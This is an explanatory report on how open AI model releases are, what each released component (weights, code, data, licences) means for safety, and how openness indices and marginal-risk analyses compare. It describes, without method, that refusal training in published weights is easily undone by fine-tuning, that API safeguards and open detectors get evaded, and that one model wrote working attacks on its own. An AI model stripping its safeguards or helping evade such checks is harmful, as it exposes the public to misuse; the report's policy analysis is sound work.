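# Degrees of openness in AI releases and what each released component means for safety

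## What an AI release consists of and the range from closed to open

An AI release gives people outside the developer's organisation access to a model or to parts of one. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has several parts: the numbers it learned in training, the software that trained it, the text it learned from, the documents that describe it and the legal terms that govern its use. The developer can publish or withhold each of these release components separately, so the word "open" covers releases that have little in common. One company posts a file of numbers and a short description, while another posts everything, including the logs of its training runs. Downloadable models made up more than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025, according to the OECD article *AI openness*.

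### How developers make a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building a product around the model, deploying it and monitoring how it behaves in use. Each stage produces something the developer could publish. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published nearly all of this material. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it stage by stage.

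The team first cleaned a pool of text containing about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from it. This stage produced a dataset and the code used to filter and deduplicate it.

In pretraining, the training code shows the model passages from the dataset and has it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the code slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. The software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The developers of the first model in the series published more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps, according to *OLMo* (2024). Pretraining ends with a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

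Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and then reward it for good answers. At this stage they also teach it to refuse harmful requests. One base model can be the starting point for several versions. The Olmo team made one that reasons at length before it answers, another that replies directly, and a third for research on reward-based training.

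The 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, with 47 of those days spent on pretraining and its follow-up stages. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million at rental prices, excluding the research that led up to the run. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The weights hold the result of that spending, so anyone who gets a copy avoids these costs.

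A deployed AI system includes more than a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content checks. A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing the rest of the system.

### The components

*Weights* may mean the base weights, the post-trained weights or both. Alibaba released only the post-trained weights of Qwen 3 32B, so nobody outside the company can compare them with the base weights. Intermediate checkpoints are also weights, and they show how the model changed during training.

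A release can include three kinds of code. Training code covers everything that produces or alters the weights, including data processing and fine-tuning. Inference code loads the finished weights and generates answers. Evaluation code runs the tests on which the developer bases its claims. Someone with the weights and inference code can use a model but has no way to find out how the developer made it. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama releases include only these two components.

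The *data* similarly divide into the pretraining text, the post-training examples and the evaluation questions. Publishing the training text lets outsiders check whether it contained the evaluation questions. If it did, the model's scores overstate its ability.

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) provides the usual vocabulary for documentation. It lists 17 components and specifies a suitable licence for each. A model card gives a model's intended uses, test results and known risks. A data card summarises what a dataset contains and how the developer gathered it. A technical report explains the model's performance and use, though not always in enough detail for anyone to repeat the work.

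A release also includes licence terms, which set what a recipient may legally do with the other components. A permissive licence allows nearly anything, while a use-restricted licence permits download but forbids listed uses or users. Developers often attach ordinary software licences to weights, but weights are data and most such licences do not mention data, so their legal effect is unsettled. *The Model Openness Framework* calls this an untested grey area and recommends open-data licences instead.

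### The range of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), the first widely cited attempt to order releases by openness, sorted systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, reachable through an API (an interface for other software), downloadable, and fully open. Google's image generator Imagen was fully closed, and nobody outside the company could use it. GPT-2 was a staged release, which OpenAI published in 2019 in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. Solaiman found that, in general, outsiders can audit a more open system more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over the risks.

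Bengio and colleagues give a newer version with seven options. The table uses their examples in every row except the last, which lists Olmo 3 because Ettinger and colleagues released it as fully open.

| Option | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
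| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Adapt the model through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download all of these, but only for uses the licence allows | BLOOM (BigScience) |
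| Fully open | Use, study, change and share all of it for any purpose | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) |

The newer list sensibly drops staged release, which describes a timetable for moving in steps from any row to a lower one. Bengio and colleagues treat staged release as a precaution. The newer list also gives licence terms their own row, which changes where some models belong. Solaiman counted BLOOM, a multilingual model built by more than 1,000 researchers, among the fully open systems. In the 2026 table, it is one step short of fully open because its licence forbids certain uses.

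A single scale from closed to open simplifies how AI releases differ. A developer may publish inference code but withhold the weights, or publish the weights with almost no documentation, and neither release is more open in every respect. Several research groups have therefore scored each component of a release separately.

Publishing a model does not guarantee that people can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at its original precision took at least 11 high-end chips, which would cost about $300,000 to buy, excluding servers. By contrast, a small model that DeepSeek derived from its R1 runs on a personal computer. Cost prevents some people from using a published model, but the developer does not choose which people, and anyone can rent the hardware by the hour.

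### Open-weight and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Companies and journalists often call such models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must also provide what a person would need to modify the system: the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, and "data information".

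That last requirement caused most of the dispute, because it does not make developers release all the training data. They must describe all of it in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, what else they must do depends on the data's legal status. Developers must share data that others may copy and pass on, and must say where to get data that people can view online or buy. They may withhold data that they cannot lawfully share, such as patient records, if they describe it closely enough for, say, a hospital to assemble a matching set from its own patients.

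Kühn (2024) objected within days, in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, that the public cannot reproduce a system whose training data it cannot obtain. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that a neural network's training data are its source code, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its training data, and that the volunteers who helped draft the definition rated the training and data-processing code as more important than the data for modifying a model. It adds that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields like medicine.

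The two sides want different things from openness. Weights and code provide much of what someone needs to adapt a model, and the Open Source Initiative seems right about how people work. Someone who wants to check a model is worse off, because a description of a dataset does not let an outsider search it for hazardous material. That is a real loss for safety research. Kühn says he does not know whether fully public data is the only acceptable rule, and he expects a good answer to take a decade. A year on, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, two of the earliest critics of the Initiative's definition, told FOSS Force (2025) that they had not changed their minds.

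When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo and Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI) passed, while Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because of missing components or incompatible terms. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. A fully open model, as defined in the table's last row, meets a higher standard on data than the definition requires, because its developer publishes the training data as well as a description of it.

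Researchers and organizations also disagree about whether openness comes in degrees. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, find a yes-or-no notion too narrow for systems with so many parts. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) defends a threshold, partly because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some duties and a legal exemption needs a boundary. That is a reasonable legal argument, but a threshold doesn't help anyone assess how a given release affects safety, because two models on the same side of it can differ in every component that matters for safety.

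### Safeguards, and why publication is final

Developers restrain their models with built-in and external safeguards. A built-in safeguard is a tendency to refuse harmful requests, trained into the weights. An external safeguard runs outside the weights, such as a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs, a monitor that flags suspicious use, or a rule under which the company closes an account. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) regard safety measures in general as belonging more to the system than to the model, since a model on its own has little information about who is asking or why.

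A company that runs a model on its own servers has both built-in safeguards and external ones, such as filters. When it publishes the weights, only the built-in safeguards go with them. Someone who downloads the weights may add a filter, and a conscientious business probably will, but a person intent on misuse has no reason to. Built-in safeguards come from training, and more training can undo them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated several open-weight models for hacking ability in 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

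Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because a single download is enough to keep them in circulation. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think puts off many casual users, but a determined person will find another. A company that finds a flaw in a model it hosts can replace the model for every user at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a better version and hope that people switch. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, say such models have "no undo button". By contrast, a company that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, though a leak may take that choice away. Stability AI had planned to open its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

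The permanence of downloaded weights is useful for research. A researcher can rerun an experiment on exactly the same weights years later, while a hosted model may change or become unavailable between tests.

### One model, five releases

A company that has just finished a 32-billion-weight model and trained it to refuse requests for malicious software could do any of the following.

At the closed end of the range, a company keeps the model for internal use. Outsiders can do nothing with the model and may not know it exists. The company sees every use and can retrain or delete the model, but independent researchers cannot test whether it refuses harmful requests as intended.

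A company can offer a model through a chat app, where anyone with an account can type a request and read the answer. The company can log conversations, filter them, close accounts, swap in a new version overnight or shut the service down. Researchers can test the model's behaviour from outside, but only as far as the company's rules and filters allow.

The company opens an API with fine-tuning, so customers can now build the model into their own products and upload examples that change how it behaves. The altered model stays on the company's servers, where the company can inspect the examples, test the model and withdraw it. But the company sees less than it does with the app, because it sees the requests a customer's product sends and often not the people behind them.

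The company publishes the post-trained weights under a licence that forbids using them to write malicious software. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model offline, study its inner workings and fine-tune it for any purpose. A user who trains away the model's refusals breaks the licence, but the company receives no alert. It can take legal action against violators it learns of and ask hosting sites to remove altered copies. It can no longer monitor use, or repair or recall copies already in circulation.

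The company makes the model fully open by adding the base weights, checkpoints, code, data and documentation to the release and dropping the restrictions. A researcher can now search the training text for malicious code, compare checkpoints to see when the model learned to write it, and, with a budget like the Olmo team's, train a new model without that code. The company gives up its legal claim against people who misuse the model, though it had already lost practical control when it first released weights.

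Developers lose nearly all control over a model when they release its weights, but the scope for outside research keeps growing as they also release code, data and checkpoints. Judging "open" models as a class would miss this difference. Each component should instead be assessed by how much publishing it adds to the risk of misuse beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, what safety research it allows outsiders to do, and how much easier it makes removing the model's safeguards.

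## Studies that score how open models are

Several groups rate AI releases by listing components, setting a test for whether a developer has released each one, and turning the results into a score or a class. The groups made different choices at each step, so a model can rank in the middle of one scheme and fail to qualify for another.

### Fourteen features, added up

In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) examined 40 text generators and six image generators that their developers described as open. They judged each text model on 14 features. Five cover whether the training code is available, along with the data and weights for both the base model and the version people use. Six concern documentation, from comments in the code to peer-reviewed papers. The other three are whether the model comes as a software package, whether it has an API, and what its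 licence allows. An open feature earns 1 point, a partly open one 0.5 and a closed one 0, and all features count equally. The authors link every judgement to public evidence, so developers can contest it.

They illustrated the method with two models, both labelled "open source". The developers of BLOOMZ, the chat version of BLOOM, had published the code for training, fine-tuning and running it, and had described its data at length. Meta had published Llama 2's weights behind a consent form, along with scripts for running the model. The Llama 2 paper described the pretraining data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

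Llama 2 was typical of the big companies' releases. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low, while OLMo, BLOOMZ and AmberChat (from the research group LLM360) ranked highest. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered weights and little else, and some scored barely above ChatGPT, which the researchers included as a closed model for comparison. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion was open in most respects.

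For image generators, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse adjusted the list to cover two safeguards, watermarks and the filtering of requests. Developers earned credit for documenting what they did about each, and lost credit if they didn't disclose whether they watermarked images, regardless of what they did in practice. So even when the rating covers safeguards, it measures whether developers disclose them, not how well they protect people.

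The researchers mainly criticised openwashing, which is taking credit for openness while withholding important facts about how a model was trained and tuned. They describe "release by blogpost", in which a company announces an open model with a table of flattering test scores and no scientific paper. They also saw a legal motive, because the February 2024 text of the EU's AI Act excused openly licensed models from detailed technical documentation. A company could therefore face lighter rules by putting an open licence on its weights alone. They compare openwashing to what happened to fair-trade coffee, a grassroots label that they say Starbucks and Nestlé adopted and weakened. G7 digital ministers have since approved a "shared language" for AI openness, on 29 May 2026, according to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age*, a discussion page for a European event on open-source law.

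### The European Open Source AI Index

The same researchers now run a larger, continuously updated version, the European Open Source AI Index, at Radboud University in the Netherlands. It covers any model that its developer markets as open, with one entry per model family, and raters judge the largest model in each family. On 27 August 2026 the index had 123 entries. YuLan-Mini, a small Chinese model, ranked first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. The best-known open-weight families ranked much lower: Kimi K2.5 was 82nd, Llama 4 86th, GLM-5 88th, Mistral Large 3 96th and Qwen 118th. Many entries must be tied, because 12 features scored in half points allow only 25 different totals.

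A model family's openness ranking depends partly on what it was built from. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) reported that most new families rank in the middle, often because their developers started from a Llama or Mistral model whose data is undisclosed.

Lumo, an assistant from the software company Proton, came last. Proton replied that Lumo is not a model but a service running other people's open models, one of which the same article had praised for its openness. The European Open Source AI Index had complained that outsiders could not tell what Lumo was, and Proton's explanation tends to support that complaint. Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of openwashing when it released Mistral Large 3 without disclosing its training data, and wrote that without documented data "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible". The claim about performance goes too far,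 since anyone with the weights can test the model on new questions. But outsiders can't rule out that published test questions were in the undisclosed training data.

An index entry from December 2025 lists all 14 features, but by April 2026 the raters had dropped the software package and the API, leaving 12. The April and August lists rank the same 123 entries differently. Apertus rose from fourth to second, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 53rd to 74th. The raters probably revised their judgements, so small differences in rank deserve little weight.

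For safety purposes, the index's weakest point is its treatment of data. In *Assessing data transparency*, Blankvoort (2026) distinguishes four things a developer can disclose: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. The index's raters are satisfied by any one of them, although only the full dataset can be searched and the mixture doesn't show whether the developer tried to remove dangerous material. Blankvoort says that an "open-data" model may lack the details a particular user needs, and advises people to check for themselves.

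### Classes instead of points

*The Model Openness Framework* sorts releases into three classes and gives no partial credit. To reach a class, a developer must publish every component required for that class and the classes below it.

| Class | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
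| II, Open Tooling | All of the above, plus code for training, inference and evaluation, evaluation data and supporting software |
| I, Open Science | All of the above, plus training data, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints with training logs, and a full research paper |

Every component except training data also needs a suitable licence. Code must have one that the Open Source Initiative has approved. For weights, the framework prefers a permissive data licence but accepts approved software licences. Documents need a permissive content licence such as Creative Commons Attribution. Developers may publish training data under any terms or none. The licence requirement alone excludes many models. The framework's designers cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence.

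The designers considered classes more meaningful than a calculated index because developers can see from them which components to publish next. However, one fault can disqualify a nearly complete release. BLOOM's licence forbids certain harmful uses, so the framework labels BLOOM "source-available" and gives it no class. The same restriction barely affects its standing in the European index, which ranks BLOOM's chat version third out of 123.

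Developers classify their own releases with an online tool, and others can dispute the result. No central body checks the claims, which is a weakness in a scheme meant to stop misleading labels.

### The Artificial Analysis Openness Index

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its openness index in December 2025 for researchers, developers and customers who want to compare models. The company scores each component from 0 to 3, with up to 6 points for availability and 12 for transparency, and converts the total out of 18 to a scale from 0 to 100.

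The scale for access to weights runs from 0 for a closed model without an API to 3 for downloadable weights. A closed model whose API hides part of the output, such as its reasoning, gets 1, and one whose API shows the full output gets 2. A second scale covers the licence on the weights and gives 3 to terms that impose no meaningful limits. Two more scales, both on method, cover how much technical detail the developer discloses and whether it publishes the full training code for commercial use.

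Artificial Analysis examines data more closely than the European index does. According to its *Openness Index Methodology*, raters score pretraining and post-training data separately, each for access and for licence, and then average the two. Under the company's detailed specification, a developer that names only its sources and filtering approach earns 1 point for access. To earn 2 for pretraining data, it must describe the whole mix and publish more than a trillion tokens of it, and only complete disclosure earns 3.

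On 5 December 2026, 14 entries shared the top score of 89, according to Artificial Analysis. They came from the Allen Institute for AI, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Institute of Foundation Models, which makes the K2 models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed with 83. The lowest score, 6 (one point out of 18), went to closed models such as OpenAI's o3. All 14 leaders missed 100 because the licences on their training data require users to credit the source.

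### Two releases under three schemes

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as weights with a model card. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, released that December, is an update of the fully open Olmo 3. Applying the published criteria to both models shows how the schemes work.

The table below uses the current 12 features of the European Open Source AI Index and the points from the 2024 paper. The tests for each mark come from the index's *main-database*, and the evidence comes from its entries for *GPT OSS* and *OLMo*. The half marks are judgement calls, and another rater might shift either model's total by a point.

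| Feature | gpt-oss-120b | Olmo 3.1 32B Think |
|---|---|---|
| Data, base model | 0 | 1 |
| Data, final model | 0 | 1 |
| Weights, base model | 1 | 1 |
| Weights, final model | 1 | 1 |
| Training code | 0 | 1 |
| Code documentation | 0 | 1 |
| Hardware and architecture | 0.5 | 1 |
| Preprint | 0.5 | 1 |
| Peer-reviewed paper | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model card | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Datasheet | 0 | 1 |
| Licence | 0.5 | 1 |
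| Total out of 12 | 4 (33%) | 11 (92%) |

Half of the points for gpt-oss come from its weights. The index lists the same download link as evidence for both "base model weights" and "final model weights", so one set of files earns 2 points, although researchers get no second version to compare.

The specification from Artificial Analysis determines most of the marks because it uses these two model families among its examples. It doesn't determine the two marks for gpt-oss's method. The table gives 1 for disclosing the architecture and 0 for training code, but a generous rater might add a point.

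| Component | gpt-oss-120b | Olmo 3.1 32B Think |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | 3 | 3 |
| Licence on weights | 3 | 3 |
| Access to data (average) | 0 | 3 |
| Licence on data (average) | 0 | 1 |
| Technical detail | 1 | 3 |
| Training code | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 18 | 7 | 16 |
| Score out of 100 | 39 | 89 |

The Model Openness Framework assigns a class only if a release has every component the class requires, rather than adding up scores. OpenAI appears to have supplied five of the six components required for Class III, but no data card, so gpt-oss-120b gets no class. Its documents might also fail the framework's licence requirements, since the European index lists the open licence as covering only the weights. Olmo 3 comes with its training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs, according to the 2025 announcement on Nathan Lambert's blog Interconnects, so it should reach Class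 I if the licences on its individual components meet those requirements.

All three schemes place the Olmo model far ahead. They differ on gpt-oss, which ranks 61st of 123 in the European index, gets well over a third of the marks from Artificial Analysis, and rates no better than an unreleased model under the framework. Much of this difference comes from how the schemes treat documentation. Half of the European index's features concern documentation, Artificial Analysis awards no marks for a model card or a peer-reviewed paper, and the framework requires a short data summary for a model to qualify at all. The schemes also score licences differently. OpenAI's permissive terms get full marks from Artificial Analysis but half marks in the European index, where the test is whether the licence covers the whole project.

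### What developers release and what they keep

Developers release weights far more often than any other component. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that almost half of the text generators they assessed would look open if judged by weights alone, but only a handful would if judged by what developers revealed about instruction tuning. Few developers shared training data, and most of those in the lower half of the ranking described it only in generic terms. Peer-reviewed papers had almost disappeared. Artificial Analysis reported the same pattern in December 2025: more open weights were becoming available, but developers released data and methods much less often.

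The clearest change during 2026 was at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. At launch, Artificial Analysis named OLMo as the leader and praised NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, which scored 67. A year later, three developers shared the lead and NVIDIA's best model had reached 83. NVIDIA gained three component points, one for a freer licence on the weights and two for releasing more of its training code. Its marks for data did not change, because it still describes the whole data mix and publishes a substantial part of it.

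The most widely used open-weight families show less sign of change, and most remain in the lower half of the European index. These changes are by individual developers and don't measure the whole market, but they suggest that it is easier to get companies to release code and adopt permissive terms than to release their data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate project, scores companies' disclosures more broadly.

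### What a score can say about safety

The raters built these schemes to help people reproduce models and to keep labels accurate. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) want readers to ask how open an "open" model is, and in what way. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that safety can be a reason to withhold information and does not treat any score as ideal. The ratings work well for these purposes because they make it hard for a company to pass off a file of weights as a fully open release, and they help researchers find models with searchable training data.

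Liesenfeld and Dingemanse make the stronger claim that openness about data makes systems safer because outsiders can audit them. They cite audits that found misogynistic and pornographic material in LAION, the public image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. These audits are good evidence for publishing data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also regard companies' appeals to safety as mostly a pretext for avoiding scrutiny and legal trouble. Companies clearly have that motive, but the safety concern could still be valid, and an openness score can't show whether it is.

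A total openness score doesn't measure risk, because adding up points treats components as interchangeable. Suppose the Allen Institute had published everything about Olmo 3.1 except its weights and had offered no hosted access. The model would lose 6 points under Artificial Analysis's scoring and still score 56, above gpt-oss-120b at 39. On the European features it would keep 9 of 12 points, compared with 4 for gpt-oss. Yet nobody could download and run the withheld model, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can run and fine-tune gpt-oss. Producing a comparable model from Olmo's data and code would require a training run costing millions of dollars.

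The size of individual steps is just as unhelpful, because it has little to do with their consequences. When a company whose API hides its model's reasoning publishes the weights, it permanently gives up control over the model, and its access score rises from 1 to 3. The leading models lose the same 2 points because their data licences require a credit line. Publishing weights usually earns licence points as well, so the total gain is usually more than 2 points.

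Different releases can also get the same total. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B would earn 7 points, the same as gpt-oss, if it also got none for training code. It would score 2 points lower than gpt-oss for its more restrictive licence, but 2 points higher for its partial disclosure about data and fuller technical description combined.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse count all components equally for simplicity, and suggest that users who care most about training data count it more heavily. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) report that practitioners surveyed for MusGO, an openness rating for music generators, considered code, model weights and documentation among the more essential components. An analyst worried about misuse could base nearly all of the score on the final model's weights, while one planning safety research could favour data and base model weights. The marks for each component are public, so the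 ratings are more useful for safety as a record of who released what than as a ranking.

None of the three schemes scores how capable a model is or how well its built-in safeguards resist fine-tuning, both of which help determine how much harm it could do. The European index ranks BERT, a Google language model from 2018, 51 places above Kimi K2.5. That ranking is fair as a measure of openness, but it doesn't show which model could help an attacker.

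Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, criticise the ratings for a different reason. Each existing scheme covers only one of three things: the properties of a release, such as published weights; the actions it makes possible; or the effects people hope for, such as transparency or independence from large companies. They call a gap between these a failure of openness. For instance, a licence may permit anyone to modify a model while the cost of computing power prevents most people from doing so.

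Paris and Rismani take their remedy from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around aircraft and other complex machines. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and institutions, because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Paris and Rismani adapt five of the field's lessons and apply them to an imaginary case in which an organisation publishes the weights, code and data of a language model for a minority dialect, hoping that its speakers will adapt the model to their own needs.

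That release would score very well by the usual criteria. It could still fail because the speakers lack money or technical training, so a rater should look at the intended users and their circumstances. Regulation or exclusion from the wider AI community might stop them even if they had both. They may not know that "open source" means they can download and change the model. Someone else may own the training data and close later versions. Local institutions may adapt the model once but lack the staff to maintain it, so the authors want raters to consider how long openness will last.

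Paris and Rismani are persuasive about what the scores leave out, but they offer no replacement. They test their lessons on a fictional case and give no procedure that would lead two raters to the same answer. Judging a release by its users' circumstances would also be far harder than checking whether a file exists. They focus mainly on benefits that fail to arrive, but the same reasoning applies to misuse, which also depends on who has the skill, hardware and motive to act on a release. Those conditions change after publication, while a model's openness score stays the same. For example, the price of suitable chips limits attackers as well as researchers, and that barrier will shrink as hardware gets cheaper.

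## Arguments about which component carries which risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model release causes beyond what would have happened without it. Analysts have to make this comparison because people ran scams, broke into computers and faked photographs long before anyone published a language model. Much of the argument over open models is about how to measure marginal risk and who has to prove it.

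### Marginal risk

The standard account comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They deal with open-weight models and define marginal risk in words. As a formula, it is:

Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The added harm from publishing a model's weights depends heavily on which baseline the analyst subtracts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that criminals using existing tools cause 100 units of harm a year. They would cause 104 if a company offered its new model through an API, and 110 if it published the weights. Publishing adds 10 units compared with keeping the model private, but only 6 compared with offering the API. Kapoor and colleagues accept either baseline, but they warn against assuming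 that hosted access is safe, since people get round API safeguards too.

Their method has six steps adapted from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how.

1. Name the threat. The analyst specifies the misuse, how someone would carry it out and who that someone is, because a lone hacker and a government agency have very different resources.
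2. Describe the existing risk. Fraudsters already send scam emails tailored to their victims, for instance, and did so before open models existed.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the previous two steps. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing, and a filter can catch a scam email whether a person or a model wrote it.
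5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with any new risk, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Attackers had used automated tools to find flaws for years, defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. Photo editing had long made sexual images of real people possible, but open image models let people with no expertise produce them of a particular person. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them. Platforms can still remove the images and models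 adapted to make them.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its six-step framework for assessing risk and found that only one covered every step. It concludes that the other six, though not necessarily wrong, could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk.

The low rating for software flaws has not held up well, because it explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recounts Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and had written working attacks without human guidance. Defenders can use such a model too, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release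 Risk Management*, points out that an attacker needs only one flaw, and that defenders hesitate to install unreliable AI tools in the systems that attackers most want to reach. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. This does not refute the method, which includes the sixth step so that readers can see which assumption has failed.

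Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps aren't enough to decide whether to release a model. The steps leave out the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding the model, and they cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. The researchers also set aside scenarios in which AI systems themselves take over.

### The case for holding back

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make the opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accept that publishing a model lets outsiders check it, speeds up progress and spreads control over AI more widely. But they think that for some highly capable models the danger of misuse could be extreme enough to outweigh these benefits, and that developers should not publish those models, at least at first. Developers could pursue many of the same benefits by less risky means, such as structured access,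 in which researchers study a model through a controlled interface but do not receive the weights. Without the weights, though, researchers cannot do some kinds of research on how models work internally.

Kapoor and colleagues included Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks among the six analyses they judged incomplete. The criticism is fair, but the two groups are mostly discussing different models. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence about existing models, while Seger and colleagues are worried about future models, which can't have a record of misuse yet. Someone could consistently believe that every open model so far has added little risk and that a future model should stay closed.

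In practice, they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Gaps in the research favour release if a developer may publish unless someone demonstrates added risk, but they count against release if the developer must first demonstrate safety, which it may never manage to do. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model and can still restrict it, but a company that had published the weights could not. This is the best reason to ask more of developers as models become more capable.

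### What the US government decided

In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, studied open weights after President Biden ordered a report on them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency analysed marginal risk, meaning the risks specific to open weights rather than those of AI in general. NTIA recommended monitoring, concluding that the government should not restrict weights "at this time" but should collect and evaluate evidence and act if necessary, possibly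 by limiting access to later models.

NTIA itself admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, and Zhang finds no clear mechanism for moving from monitoring to restriction. The plan also has a timing problem, since officials who discover a danger in published weights can act only on the next model.

Federal policy has since moved towards promoting open models, as in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) criticizes the plan for treating "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing, and NTIA for looking almost entirely at weights. It credits a bipartisan House task force for writing in 2024 that developers can open some parts of a model and close others. California came closer to restricting open models. SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, would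 have imposed safety duties after release that publishers of weights could not meet. A later law, SB 53, requires leading developers to disclose how they manage risk.

### What opening each component does

The engineer Nobel and the law professors Rozenshtein and Sharma divide AI into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. System prompts are standing instructions that the developer adds to a user's requests. Controls and records include filters, usage logs and documentation such as model cards. A developer cannot publish computing power or people, but Nobel and colleagues include them because they determine who can use the other components.

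To explain the safety benefits, they imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair as she crosses a street at night. With the training data, investigators could check whether the model had learned from enough night scenes and enough people like her. With the weights, they could examine how the model makes decisions. The logs might show whether the car failed to detect her, mistook her for a shadow or braked too late. Each component provides different evidence, so someone with only the weights would know little about the crash itself.

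Nobel and colleagues consider the risk most acute for weights, because their release can't be undone. Published data can expose health records or intimate photographs. People can use published controls to learn how to evade them. For example, makers of fake videos can adjust their work until an open detector passes it. The messaging service Signal publishes most of its software but keeps its spam-detection code secret for this reason. Detailed logs can reveal a system's blind spots and its users' private information.

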